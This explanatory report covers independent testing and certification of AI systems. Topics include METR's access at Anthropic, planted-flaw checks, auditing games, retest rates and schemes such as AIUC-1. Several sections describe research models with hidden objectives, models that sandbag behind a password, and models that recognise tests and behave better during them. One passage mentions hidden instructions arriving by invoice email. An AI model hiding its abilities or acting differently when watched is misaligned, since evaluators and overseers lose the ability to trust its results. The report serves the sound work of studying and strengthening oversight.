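These proposals remain mostly untested, but developers have begun to admit outside evaluators, negotiating terms case by case. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

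Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

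Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

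Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the hidden text. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has a weaker position because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A developer with that power can suppress a bad review, just as a bond issuer can drop an unflattering rating. Anthropic says it will consider wider rights for SecureBio after this review.

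These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant power over this because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

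METR's first reports under the new terms appeared three weeks later, on 5 November. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A tester afraid of losing its access would have had a reason to omit that disagreement.

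According to the other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

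Readers can see from that list how much they are taking on trust, but they can't use it to check METR's reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have drawn different conclusions. A second team with the same access could write its own assessment before seeing METR's. Two independent assessments would help the public more than a longer summary of the redacted pages.

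Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that regulators choose the bank examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, a concern experts raised with Reuters. A published disagreement is good evidence of METR's independence, but it doesn't reveal which reviewers a developer declined to invite.

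### Who pays the embedded evaluators

METR refuses money from AI companies and pays its staff from donations, so their salaries don't depend on a developer's next contract. Reuters doesn't report payment terms for SecureBio or Accenture's Faculty, but Faculty is a commercial firm and presumably charges for its work.

METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, and at Anthropic it also gets hardware and office space. Free use is easier to defend than cash because METR cannot pay salaries with it. An unreleased model also has no market price at which METR could buy access, so the developer has to provide access for the test to happen.

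Still, at the rate METR and Redwood used the credits in the Hugging Face investigation, enough for a year of 220 working days would cost nearly $15 million. A developer that disliked a report could reduce the allowance without formally ending the relationship, and METR would have to run fewer trials or find the money elsewhere.

A contract could reduce this risk by fixing the computing allowance before testing begins and letting the tester disclose any later cut. A common fund could go further and buy the computing for the tester, at least for released models. The developer would still control access to its unreleased models, and only a law could remove that control.

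## How to tell thorough testing from nominal testing

Having an outside pool or an insurer pay testers can remove their reason to please the developer, but they still save money by doing less. Nominal testing produces a report or certificate but has little chance of finding a serious failure. A payer who wants to reward effort therefore needs a way to measure it besides the report.

### Planting known flaws

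The payer can plant flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the tester finds. An engineer might give the bank's chatbot a phrase that unlocks another customer's balance, or make it misquote fees to anyone who writes in Spanish. Testers know that some jobs contain planted flaws, but not which jobs.

Say the payer plants five flaws and requires the tester to find four. If the tester finds each flaw with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

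5*s*^4(1 − *s*) + *s*^5.

The first term is the chance of finding exactly four, with a factor of 5 because the tester could miss any one of the five. The second is the chance of finding them all. A thorough tester with an *s* of 0.9 passes with probability 5 × 0.6561 × 0.1 + 0.5905 = 0.919, while a light tester with an *s* of 0.4 passes with probability 5 × 0.0256 × 0.6 + 0.0102 = 0.087. The table compares this rule with some others.

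| Flaws planted | Flaws the tester must find | Thorough testers who pass | Light testers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 99% | 32% |
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 9% |
| 5 | 5 | 59% | 1% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 1% |

If half of all testers are light, a tester who finds four of the five has a 91% chance of being thorough. For one who finds eight of ten, the chance is about 99%.

These figures depend on the flaws being different from one another. A tester who never uploads a document to the chatbot will miss every flaw in how it handles documents, so the payer learns little more from five such flaws than from one. The flaws also have to resemble real ones, or testers will learn to hunt for them and neglect everything else. The developer should not choose the flaws, because it could pick easy ones or warn a favoured tester, but whoever does choose them needs enough access to alter the system. Some copies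 should contain no planted flaws, so that a tester cannot pass by flagging everything.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to discover it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran an early game in 2025, in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. People who know the answer cannot play the same game again, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor.

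The researchers gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It tried each model 16 times with each set of tools.

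| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changes to the model's internal signals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose opening words a helper model wrote | 51.6% |
| Many user messages that the target model itself wrote | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

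In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them on the target model and gave the auditor all the results. These tools don't need access to the target's internals, but they need more control over its input than a chat window offers. Tools that read or changed the internals helped with some models, raising the average success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, which was trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

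A list of tools in a test report is weak evidence of what the tester did, because a tester may not use every tool it has. In two-thirds of the runs where the auditor could use raw text but had no helper model, it never used raw text.

A payer also needs to know how hard the flaws are to find before setting a pass mark. An auditor that finds 58% of flaws would find at least four out of five only about 30% of the time, and one that finds 35.5% would do so about 6% of the time. The four-out-of-five rule would therefore fail most honest testers when flaws are this subtle. The payer should first have a few trusted teams search for the flaws at full effort, then set the mark from their results. Difficulty also varies between flaws. Using chat alone, the auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely noticed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

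*AuditBench* is easier than real testing in one respect, because the auditor knew there was something to find and lost nothing by guessing wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at Britain's AI Security Institute that penalised false alarms. The aim was to find models that sandbag, meaning they hide what they can do. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were sound but had distracting quirks, such as frequent double negatives.

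The searchers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal signals. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three sound models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, one fewer than if they had declared every model sound.

Those 240 hours are 30 working days, which would cost $90,000 at the invented frontier rate of $3,000 a day. Even specialists who tried hard got most answers wrong, so a bad score on seeded flaws doesn't prove that a tester was lazy, and the payer also needs records of the work.

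Being allowed to train the models helped most. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Training also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred. Removing it may be enough for a tester who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may reveal their abilities more easily than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

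### Comparing two teams

Two teams that test the same system separately can measure each other without any planted flaws. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all faults. If its 15 are half, there are about 30 in total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The first team found 20 faults and the second found 15, including 10 that both found. Together they found 25 different faults out of an estimated 30, which leaves about five unfound. The overlap also indicates how thorough each team was. The second team found 50% of the first team's faults, and the first found 67% of the second's. A team that tested lightly would miss most of the faults the other found.

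The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the usual formula for its margin of error gives a total between 25 and about 36. The estimate also depends on how someone decides whether two reports describe the same fault. If a strict judge matched only six pairs instead of ten, it would rise from 30 to 50.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes each team is no more likely to find a fault the other team found than one it missed. This assumption fails when the teams share methods. Suppose the system has 60 faults, of which 30 respond to typed attacks in English and 30 appear only when someone uploads a file. If both teams only type in English, they could report 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common. The calculation would then estimate 30 faults in total, with five unfound, when 35 were actually unfound. Teams that read the same papers and download the same attack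 software could easily overlook the same faults.

A buyer's instructions can have the same effect. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions asked testers to surface any bad behaviour, and others named a single area of risk. The researchers then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, changing only the instructions. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Two teams with the same instructions may therefore overlook the same faults.

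Giving the teams different instructions can cause the opposite error. If one team tests only in English and the other only in Spanish, they may find only two faults in common, and the formula would give a total of 150. The buyer should ask both teams to cover the same harms but let each choose its own methods. A separate estimate for each kind of fault would also help, though each would rest on fewer findings. Even then, the buyer should treat the result as a minimum, because it leaves out faults that neither team could find.

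### How often to retest

Repeating the full test for every job is too expensive, so a checker would retest only some jobs, as the regulator's back-checks did in Gujarat. The retest rate needed to deter superficial testing depends on how often a retest exposes it.

The light tester from the earlier examples, who finds two flaws in ten, misses a serious flaw in 24% of jobs, and the thorough one, who finds nine in ten, in 3%. A thorough checker whose misses are independent would then find a missed flaw after 21.6% of light tests and 2.7% of thorough ones. Light work raises the chance of a bad result by only 19 percentage points, well below the 50% chance of exposure in the previous section's example. If exposure costs the tester $5 million and light work saves $150,000, the checker has to retest at least

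$150,000 / (0.189 × $5 million) = 16%

of jobs. At $1.6 million for each retest, this adds about $260,000 to the average job. If the developer still chooses the tester, and $300,000 of expected business depends on mild findings, the rate rises to 48%.

Planting known flaws makes each check far more informative. If the checker plants five flaws and requires the tester to find four, the same light tester fails more than 99% of the time and the thorough one 8%. The checker then needs to plant flaws in only about 3% of jobs, or 10% if the developer chooses the tester. A thorough tester would still lose an average of about $13,000 a job to unlucky failures, so the checker should require a second failure before imposing the full penalty, or the fee should cover the risk.

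These rates treat testing as either light or thorough, with nothing in between. Economists use inspection games to study cases where one side chooses how far to cut corners and the other chooses how closely to check. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies such a game to machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of a person's data from a trained model at that person's request. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so its operator is tempted to cut corners.

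Let ε measure how loosely the operator unlearns, with zero meaning complete removal. One inspection misses the problem with probability e^(−ε), so *m* independent inspections catch it with probability

1 − e^(−*m*ε).

An inspector who collects a fine *F* for each violation and pays *k* for each inspection should keep adding inspections until the last one brings in only as much in expected fines as it costs. This gives

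*m* = ln(*F*ε/*k*) / ε,

or no inspections at all if ε is below *k*/*F*. The table shows the result when the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection, a ratio that Lin and colleagues use in their simulations. The number of inspections can be a fraction because it is an average.

| How loosely the operator unlearns (ε) | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
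| 0.10 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 95% |

A few inspections are enough to find gross neglect. Moderate corner-cutting takes the most inspections to find, and very slight corner-cutting is not worth looking for. If safety testing follows the same pattern, back-checks will stop testers from skipping weeks of work but not from skipping the last day or two.

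The inspector in the model always does better overall by announcing the number of inspections in advance, because the operator responds to that number. However, an inspector who cares mainly about fines and costs will announce fewer inspections and accept looser unlearning, while one who cares enough about compliance has no reason to cut back. A body that checks AI testers could likewise publish its retest rate, as long as it kept secret which jobs it would retest.

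Several of the model's assumptions fit safety testing poorly. It assumes that both sides know how much accuracy the operator loses by unlearning, that the inspector always uses the best possible test, and that inspections are independent, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tests of one model may share errors. A single failed inspection is enough for a fine, so if each inspection had a 5% chance of a false alarm, seven inspections would get about 30% of fully compliant operators fined. The main analysis leaves out false alarms, although Lin and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold when false alarms are included. The simulations use a tiny model that recognises handwritten digits, and the game is between a regulator and an operator. This setup helps to explain which kinds of light work a checker can deter, but it can't be used to set a retest rate for AI testers.

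### What a test report should state

Checkers and readers can judge a tester's effort only if the tester records it. The table lists what each report should contain.

| What to state | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Expert hours and the dates of the work | Whether the testers had time to go beyond standard attacks |
| Access | Whether they could switch off safeguards, see internals or train the model |
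| Model version, instructions and connected tools | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
| Trials and failures in each test | What failure rate the result can rule out |
| The testers' own instructions | Which harms they were looking for |
| Methods not tried, and why | Which failures the test had little chance of finding |
| Redactions, and who asked for them | Whether the missing text affects the conclusions |

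Several publications have called for parts of this list. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that every finding state the version, the permitted uses, what the review left out and how each omission limits the conclusion. Feffer and colleagues consider red-teaming results impossible to interpret without the instructions behind them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends transparency as the default, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, it makes an exception for details that could help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons. This exception seldom justifies leaving out the items in the table, because an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that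 a tester worked for 18 days or ran 3,000 trials.

A report should also explain why the developer wanted the test. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists confirming safety claims, adding independent methods and supplementing the developer's expertise as purposes in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). A tester hired to confirm a claim might only rerun the developer's own questions, which would help catch false scores but would miss any problem those questions don't cover.

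The best-known standard for testers' working conditions is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* lists METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND and AVERI among the forum's founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. The members know how long good work takes, but they also benefit from a standard that gives them more time, so the AI Office's endorsement adds some credibility.

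In practice, testers get far less time than the AEF-1 standard, which is at least 20 business days for many independent evaluations. SecureBio received a fifth of that minimum for OpenAI's Astra. The engagements in Feffer and colleagues' review generally ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, so even the long ones lasted only about half the minimum, though many were academic exercises with narrower aims than a pre-release test.

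Readers often can't make this comparison for a particular model, because system cards tend to include little about how outside testers worked, though there are exceptions. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, a reader asked which version it had tested. METR's Lucas Sato replied that it was gpt-5-thinking, and that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this point than METR's report. He also listed the redactions, which covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and said that none had affected METR's conclusions. METR could not say the same of its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, where redactions hid most of the key evidence. Readers could not have distinguished the two cases if they had been told only that material was redacted.

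Testers can exaggerate their effort, so a checker needs to see their records. Trials are easy to confirm because both the developer's and the tester's logs record the time and token count of each one. Human hours are harder to confirm. Both measures become less reliable once pay depends on them, since a tester can stretch out the hours or send thousands of near-identical prompts. Instead of paying by the hour or trial, a payer could require a minimum number of each and reserve any bonus for finding deliberately planted flaws or other faults that a second team confirms.

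### When the model recognises the test

A tester who passes every check on effort can still get the wrong answer if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which frontier models picked up signs that they were in a test, behaved differently during one, or lowered their performance to match a weaker model. These results show that models can do this, but not how often they do it in real safety tests. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought basic monitoring would probably catch any model available at the time that hid its abilities, but more capable models have come out since then.

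The trial counts in the section on deployment sensitivity are too low if a system recognises some tests and behaves better in them. Suppose the travel chatbot fails once in 1,000 real conversations, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. The tester would then see, on average, one failure in 10,000 trials. The chance of the chatbot getting through 3,000 trials without a failure would be 74%, compared with 5% if it recognised no tests. The tester would need about 30,000 trials to bring that chance back down to 5%. If the chatbot recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the failure.

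Reading the model's answers more carefully may not reveal sandbagging. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's answers, so their deliberate mistakes looked like real ones. Measuring internal signals worked better, identifying one of the sandbaggers on many tests, but double negatives and other quirks set off false alarms. Training the model on a single correct answer worked because it did not depend on detecting the sandbagging. However, the training question has to come from the same test, and someone has to know the right answer, which is easier for a chemistry exam than for a month-long hacking campaign.

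Testers can also make their tests harder for the model to recognise as tests. The travel company can replay real conversations from its logs with the names changed, and run its tests through the same software that customers use. A frontier tester can rarely do this for dangerous requests, since few real examples exist and the model must not reach real targets. It therefore has a greater need for permission to train the model, or at least to see the model's internal signals and reasoning.

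The payer can check whether these precautions work by planting a flaw. It could train a copy of the model to misbehave only when nothing in the conversation suggests a test, and include that copy among those sent to testers. A tester whose prompts looked artificial would find nothing wrong with it, however many trials the report listed.

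## How a safety certificate is issued, kept current and withdrawn

Few people who depend on a safety test see the records that show how thorough it was. A customer of the payments firm from the earlier examples would probably see only a certificate. How much the customer can learn from it depends on what the certifier examined, who decided to issue it and what has changed since.

### From a standard to a certificate

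A certificate starts with a standard, a written list of requirements that an outsider can check. "The agent must refuse to pay any account that is not on the approved list" is a much better requirement than "The agent must be secure." A tester can check the first by trying to make the agent pay an unlisted account, but two honest testers could disagree about whether an agent is secure.

Next, an accreditation body checks that the testers and certifiers are competent. In older industries it uses rules from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, which must show that their methods work, estimate the margin of error in their results and, where possible, compare them with other laboratories' results. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. A laboratory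 reports what it measured, and a certifier decides whether the results meet the standard. One organisation can do both jobs if it follows both sets of rules.

The payments firm then applies and agrees with the certifier which system and use the certificate will cover. A firm can make the test much easier by narrowing what the certificate covers. If it covers only the part of the agent that reads invoices, the agent can pass even though the part that sends money is full of flaws.

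After the laboratory has run its tests, someone who took no part in them reviews the results and decides whether to grant the certificate, as ISO/IEC 17065 requires. The standard also forbids certifiers from consulting for their clients, because they would end up judging their own advice.

The certifier publishes the certificate and keeps checking the product, which is known as surveillance. If it finds a problem, it can withdraw the certificate or suspend it until the firm fixes the problem. According to AI CERTs, a training company, certificates from UL, a large American product-testing company, last three years, with a visit every year. UL can suspend a certificate without notice if the product changes, and a manufacturer that loses its certificate must remove UL's mark. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is still valid. A public register would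 be better for AI, because few customers will think to ask.

### Certifying a process, an agent or a developer

The best-established AI certificate covers how a company manages its AI and does not test any AI system. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023 that describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, check its own work and correct mistakes. According to the price guide *ISO 42001 Certification Cost*, auditors first review the company's documents and then check whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit every year. The guide lists costs of $5,000 to $25,000 based on the organisation's size and $7,000 to $30,000 based on the scope of its AI work. A serious test of a frontier model costs far more.

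Certifiers of management systems follow another set of rules, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI, the British standards body, says the new standard ensures that auditors have standardised skills and work with enough rigour. For about a year and a half before its publication, companies could get certified by auditors who had no international rules specific to AI.

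A company can manage its AI in an orderly way and still run a dangerous system. The payments firm could record that its agent misdirects one payment in 5,000, have a senior manager accept that risk, and keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A certificate for the agent itself would have to address those errors. Certifying a whole developer, including its unreleased models, security and decision-making, is still a proposal.

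| Subject | Example | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management process | ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has procedures for AI risks and follows them | Whether any particular system is safe |
| One agent | AIUC-1 | The named agent had certain safeguards and passed certain tests | Whether a later version, or another agent, would pass |
| Whole developer | Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | The company's practices matched its claims, with a stated level of confidence | Whether products that others build on its models are safe |

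A company can hold more than one kind of certificate. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, noticed in August 2026 that the coding company Cursor had begun to list both an ISO/IEC 42001 and an AIUC-1 certificate. A buyer would still need to ask which of Cursor's agents the AIUC-1 certificate covers.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that the start-up launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, counts 51 requirements in six groups. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the count changes.

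| Group | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limit the data an agent can reach, and keep customers' data separate |
| Security | Test the agent's resistance to attacks |
| Safety | List the risks, test before launch, and have outsiders test for harmful answers |
| Reliability | Have outsiders test for invented facts and unauthorised use of tools |
| Accountability | Keep logs, approve changes, plan for failures, and tell users they are dealing with an AI |
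| Society | Guard against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse |

The requirements depend on what the agent can do, and some are optional. In July 2026 AIUC described its standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. The vendor must show how it restricts the agent's tools, limits its transactions and logs its actions, and a tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary safeguard, and mechanisms that let staff intervene are optional, so a buyer of a certified payments agent should check whether anyone can stop it in the middle of a payment.

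Getting the certificate takes five to ten weeks for a company that already manages its AI well, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC approved, says the later steps begin with AIUC's staff helping the company fill any gaps in its policies and software. AIUC then tests the agent with realistic attacks, and an auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, another auditing firm, says auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs as well as policy documents. AIUC makes the final decision and issues the certificate.

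An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), the auditor performs the tests. AIUC's account differs, and AIUC is the better authority on its own scheme. Mindgard sells testing tools, so it gains when companies worry about passing. Mindgard found no list price for certification and no published procedure for handling an agent that fails a quarterly test, so a customer can't tell from a ten-month-old certificate whether the agent has failed since it was issued.

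Mindgard reports that the tests use more than 5,000 attack scenarios, many of which are variations on the same attack. Even 5,000 independent trials would be far too few to show that the payments agent fails less than once in 50,000 invoices. Attack scenarios also differ from ordinary invoices, so they are poor evidence about accidents. A pass does show that the agent resisted many known attacks, which is more than a customer learns from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

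The AIUC-1 certificate gives the least assurance about the most serious harms. CompliancePoint lists a requirement that companies "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society groups, and advises buyers to find out what testing supports them. Without that information, the certificate is not evidence that a tester tried to misuse the agent for a catastrophic attack.

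### AIUC's conflicting roles

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, helps clients prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 could not also help its clients prepare. The auditor Schellman says that it only assesses and gives no advice, but AIUC still has a conflict of interest because it tests the safeguards it helped to build.

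Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008. He adds that the vendor decides which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. The vendor cannot shop around for the technical tests, since AIUC runs them all. But if AIUC lowers its standards, the vendor has no stricter tester to choose.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC, which gives it a reason to test well. AIUC claims in Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million. But Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies and sets the premiums, while partners, reportedly including Beazley, pay the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on the size of the claims.

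This incentive is much weaker than an insurer's, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose AIUC earns $15,000 in commission on a policy, plus $20,000 if the year passes without a large claim, and that a doubtful agent has a 20% chance of causing a $5 million loss. AIUC would expect to earn $31,000 from the policy, while its partner insurer would expect to pay out $1 million. An insurer that lost money this way would eventually end the arrangement, and AIUC would lose all its future commissions. That threat gives AIUC a reason to be careful, but it works slowly and only for harms that lead to insurance claims.

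AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should inform a bank's judgement without replacing it, and that relying on a few assurance providers could give many institutions the same false confidence. The simplest improvement would be for another organisation to run the tests, or at least repeat some of them and publish how often its results differ from AIUC's.

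### Four levels of assurance for a developer

An auditor of a whole developer has to decide how much of what the company says to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for AIUC, define their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) largely by how much the auditor relies on the company's word. The table includes their January 2026 forecasts of when each level would become feasible.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors take on trust | Feasible |
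|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of one system, with its safety filters on or off, and see a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Auditors get deeper access to the main systems, safety documents, samples of training logs and staff interviews | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
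| AAL-3, high | Several years. Auditors have full access to all models and can examine any decision | That their monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams also inspect hardware and make visits at short notice | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

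The last two forecasts assumed that large investments would begin soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

The levels differ most in the kinds of dishonesty they can expose. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it would miss deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's tests, so they can notice if the company published only the flattering results. They could still miss a secret training run, which an AAL-3 audit would probably find by accounting for how the company used its computers.

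Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They suggest "most advanced" could mean any company that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. At the invented frontier rate of $3,000 a day, the AAL-1 budget would pay for 100 to 200 expert days, with nothing left for computing.

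METR's work inside Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2. Donors fund METR, which meets the AAL-3 rule that auditors' pay must not come from the company they audit, but Anthropic limits METR's access, so it lacks the full view of the models that AAL-3 requires.

An assurance level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A certificate therefore has to state both the standard the company met and how sure the auditors are that it met it.

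### Why AI certificates go stale

The firm that runs an AI agent may change it every few weeks, whereas a certified kettle stays much the same for years. If the payments firm makes a significant change to its agent once every 60 days on average, at random times, the chance that the certified version is still in use after *t* days is e^(−*t*/60). That is 22% after 90 days and 0.2% after a year, so a yearly certificate will almost certainly be out of date by the time it expires.

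Changes to the model are the most obvious cause. The payments firm may not know about them, because the developer can update the model without changing its name. Auditors at AAL-2 would check for such changes with a statistical signature. For example, they could send the model a fixed set of prompts during the audit and later see whether the model on sale still gives similar answers.

New tools can be just as important. If the firm connects its agent to an email inbox, anyone who knows the address can send it an invoice with hidden instructions. New uses matter too, even when the software stays the same. An agent certified to pay known suppliers may do badly at refunding strangers, who have more reason to lie to it. AIUC's list of changes that should prompt a new assessment also includes new permissions, more customers and newly discovered threats, which can make a certificate out of date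 even if the system hasn't changed.

Scheduled tests catch such changes late. If the tester returns every three months, a change goes untested for an average of about 45 days, during which the payments agent handles around 12,300 invoices. If the change makes it fail once in 1,000 invoices, the firm can expect about 12 failures, costing roughly $600,000 at $50,000 each. A certificate that lapses when the system changes would prompt a test before most of that damage occurs.

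Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year and examine each new model or serious incident as it came up, while software would continuously monitor a product's settings. The certificate would list the conditions it depends on and stop being valid when one of them no longer held. UL's power to suspend certificates follows the same principle. AI developers and auditors have not agreed on how large a change must be to affect a certificate.

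If every small edit voided the certificate, the payments firm would have a reason to delay security repairs or hide them, which could make its systems less safe. AIUC recommends retesting only the affected parts when the company can show that the rest is unchanged. This works well for a new spending limit, which an engineer can check separately, but badly for a new model, which may change any of the agent's behaviour.

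### A certificate for the payments agent

The invented certificate below states these conditions in a form a customer could read. Its assurance level uses the name AAL-1 from Brundage and colleagues, although they designed their levels for frontier developers.

| Item | Text of the certificate |
|---|---|
| **System** | Payments agent 4.2, with the model version, instructions and tools listed in the annex |
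| **Permitted use** | Paying invoices of up to $50,000 from suppliers on the approved list, up to 100,000 invoices a year |
| **Standard** | Payments Agent Standard, version 3 |
| **Test results** | No wrong payments in 150,000 independent trials on ordinary invoices. An agent that failed once in 50,000 invoices would pass this test only one time in twenty. Two experts attacked the agent for 20 days each and could not redirect a payment. |
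| **Assurance level** | Limited. The laboratory tested the working agent but relied on the firm's own account of its staff controls. |
| **Not covered** | Fraud by the firm's employees, and any other product that uses the same model |
| **Issued and expires** | 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027, with retests due by 1 March, 1 June and 1 September |
| **Void immediately if** | The model changes; the agent gains a new tool or account; anyone raises the payment limit or removes an approval step; or the firm puts the agent to a new use |
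| **Suspended if** | The firm misses or fails a retest; the agent pays the wrong account; it handles more than 100,000 invoices in a year; or someone demonstrates a successful attack |
| **Decision** | Made by a named reviewer who took no part in the tests |
| **Current status** | See the public register. A copy of this certificate does not prove that it is still valid. |

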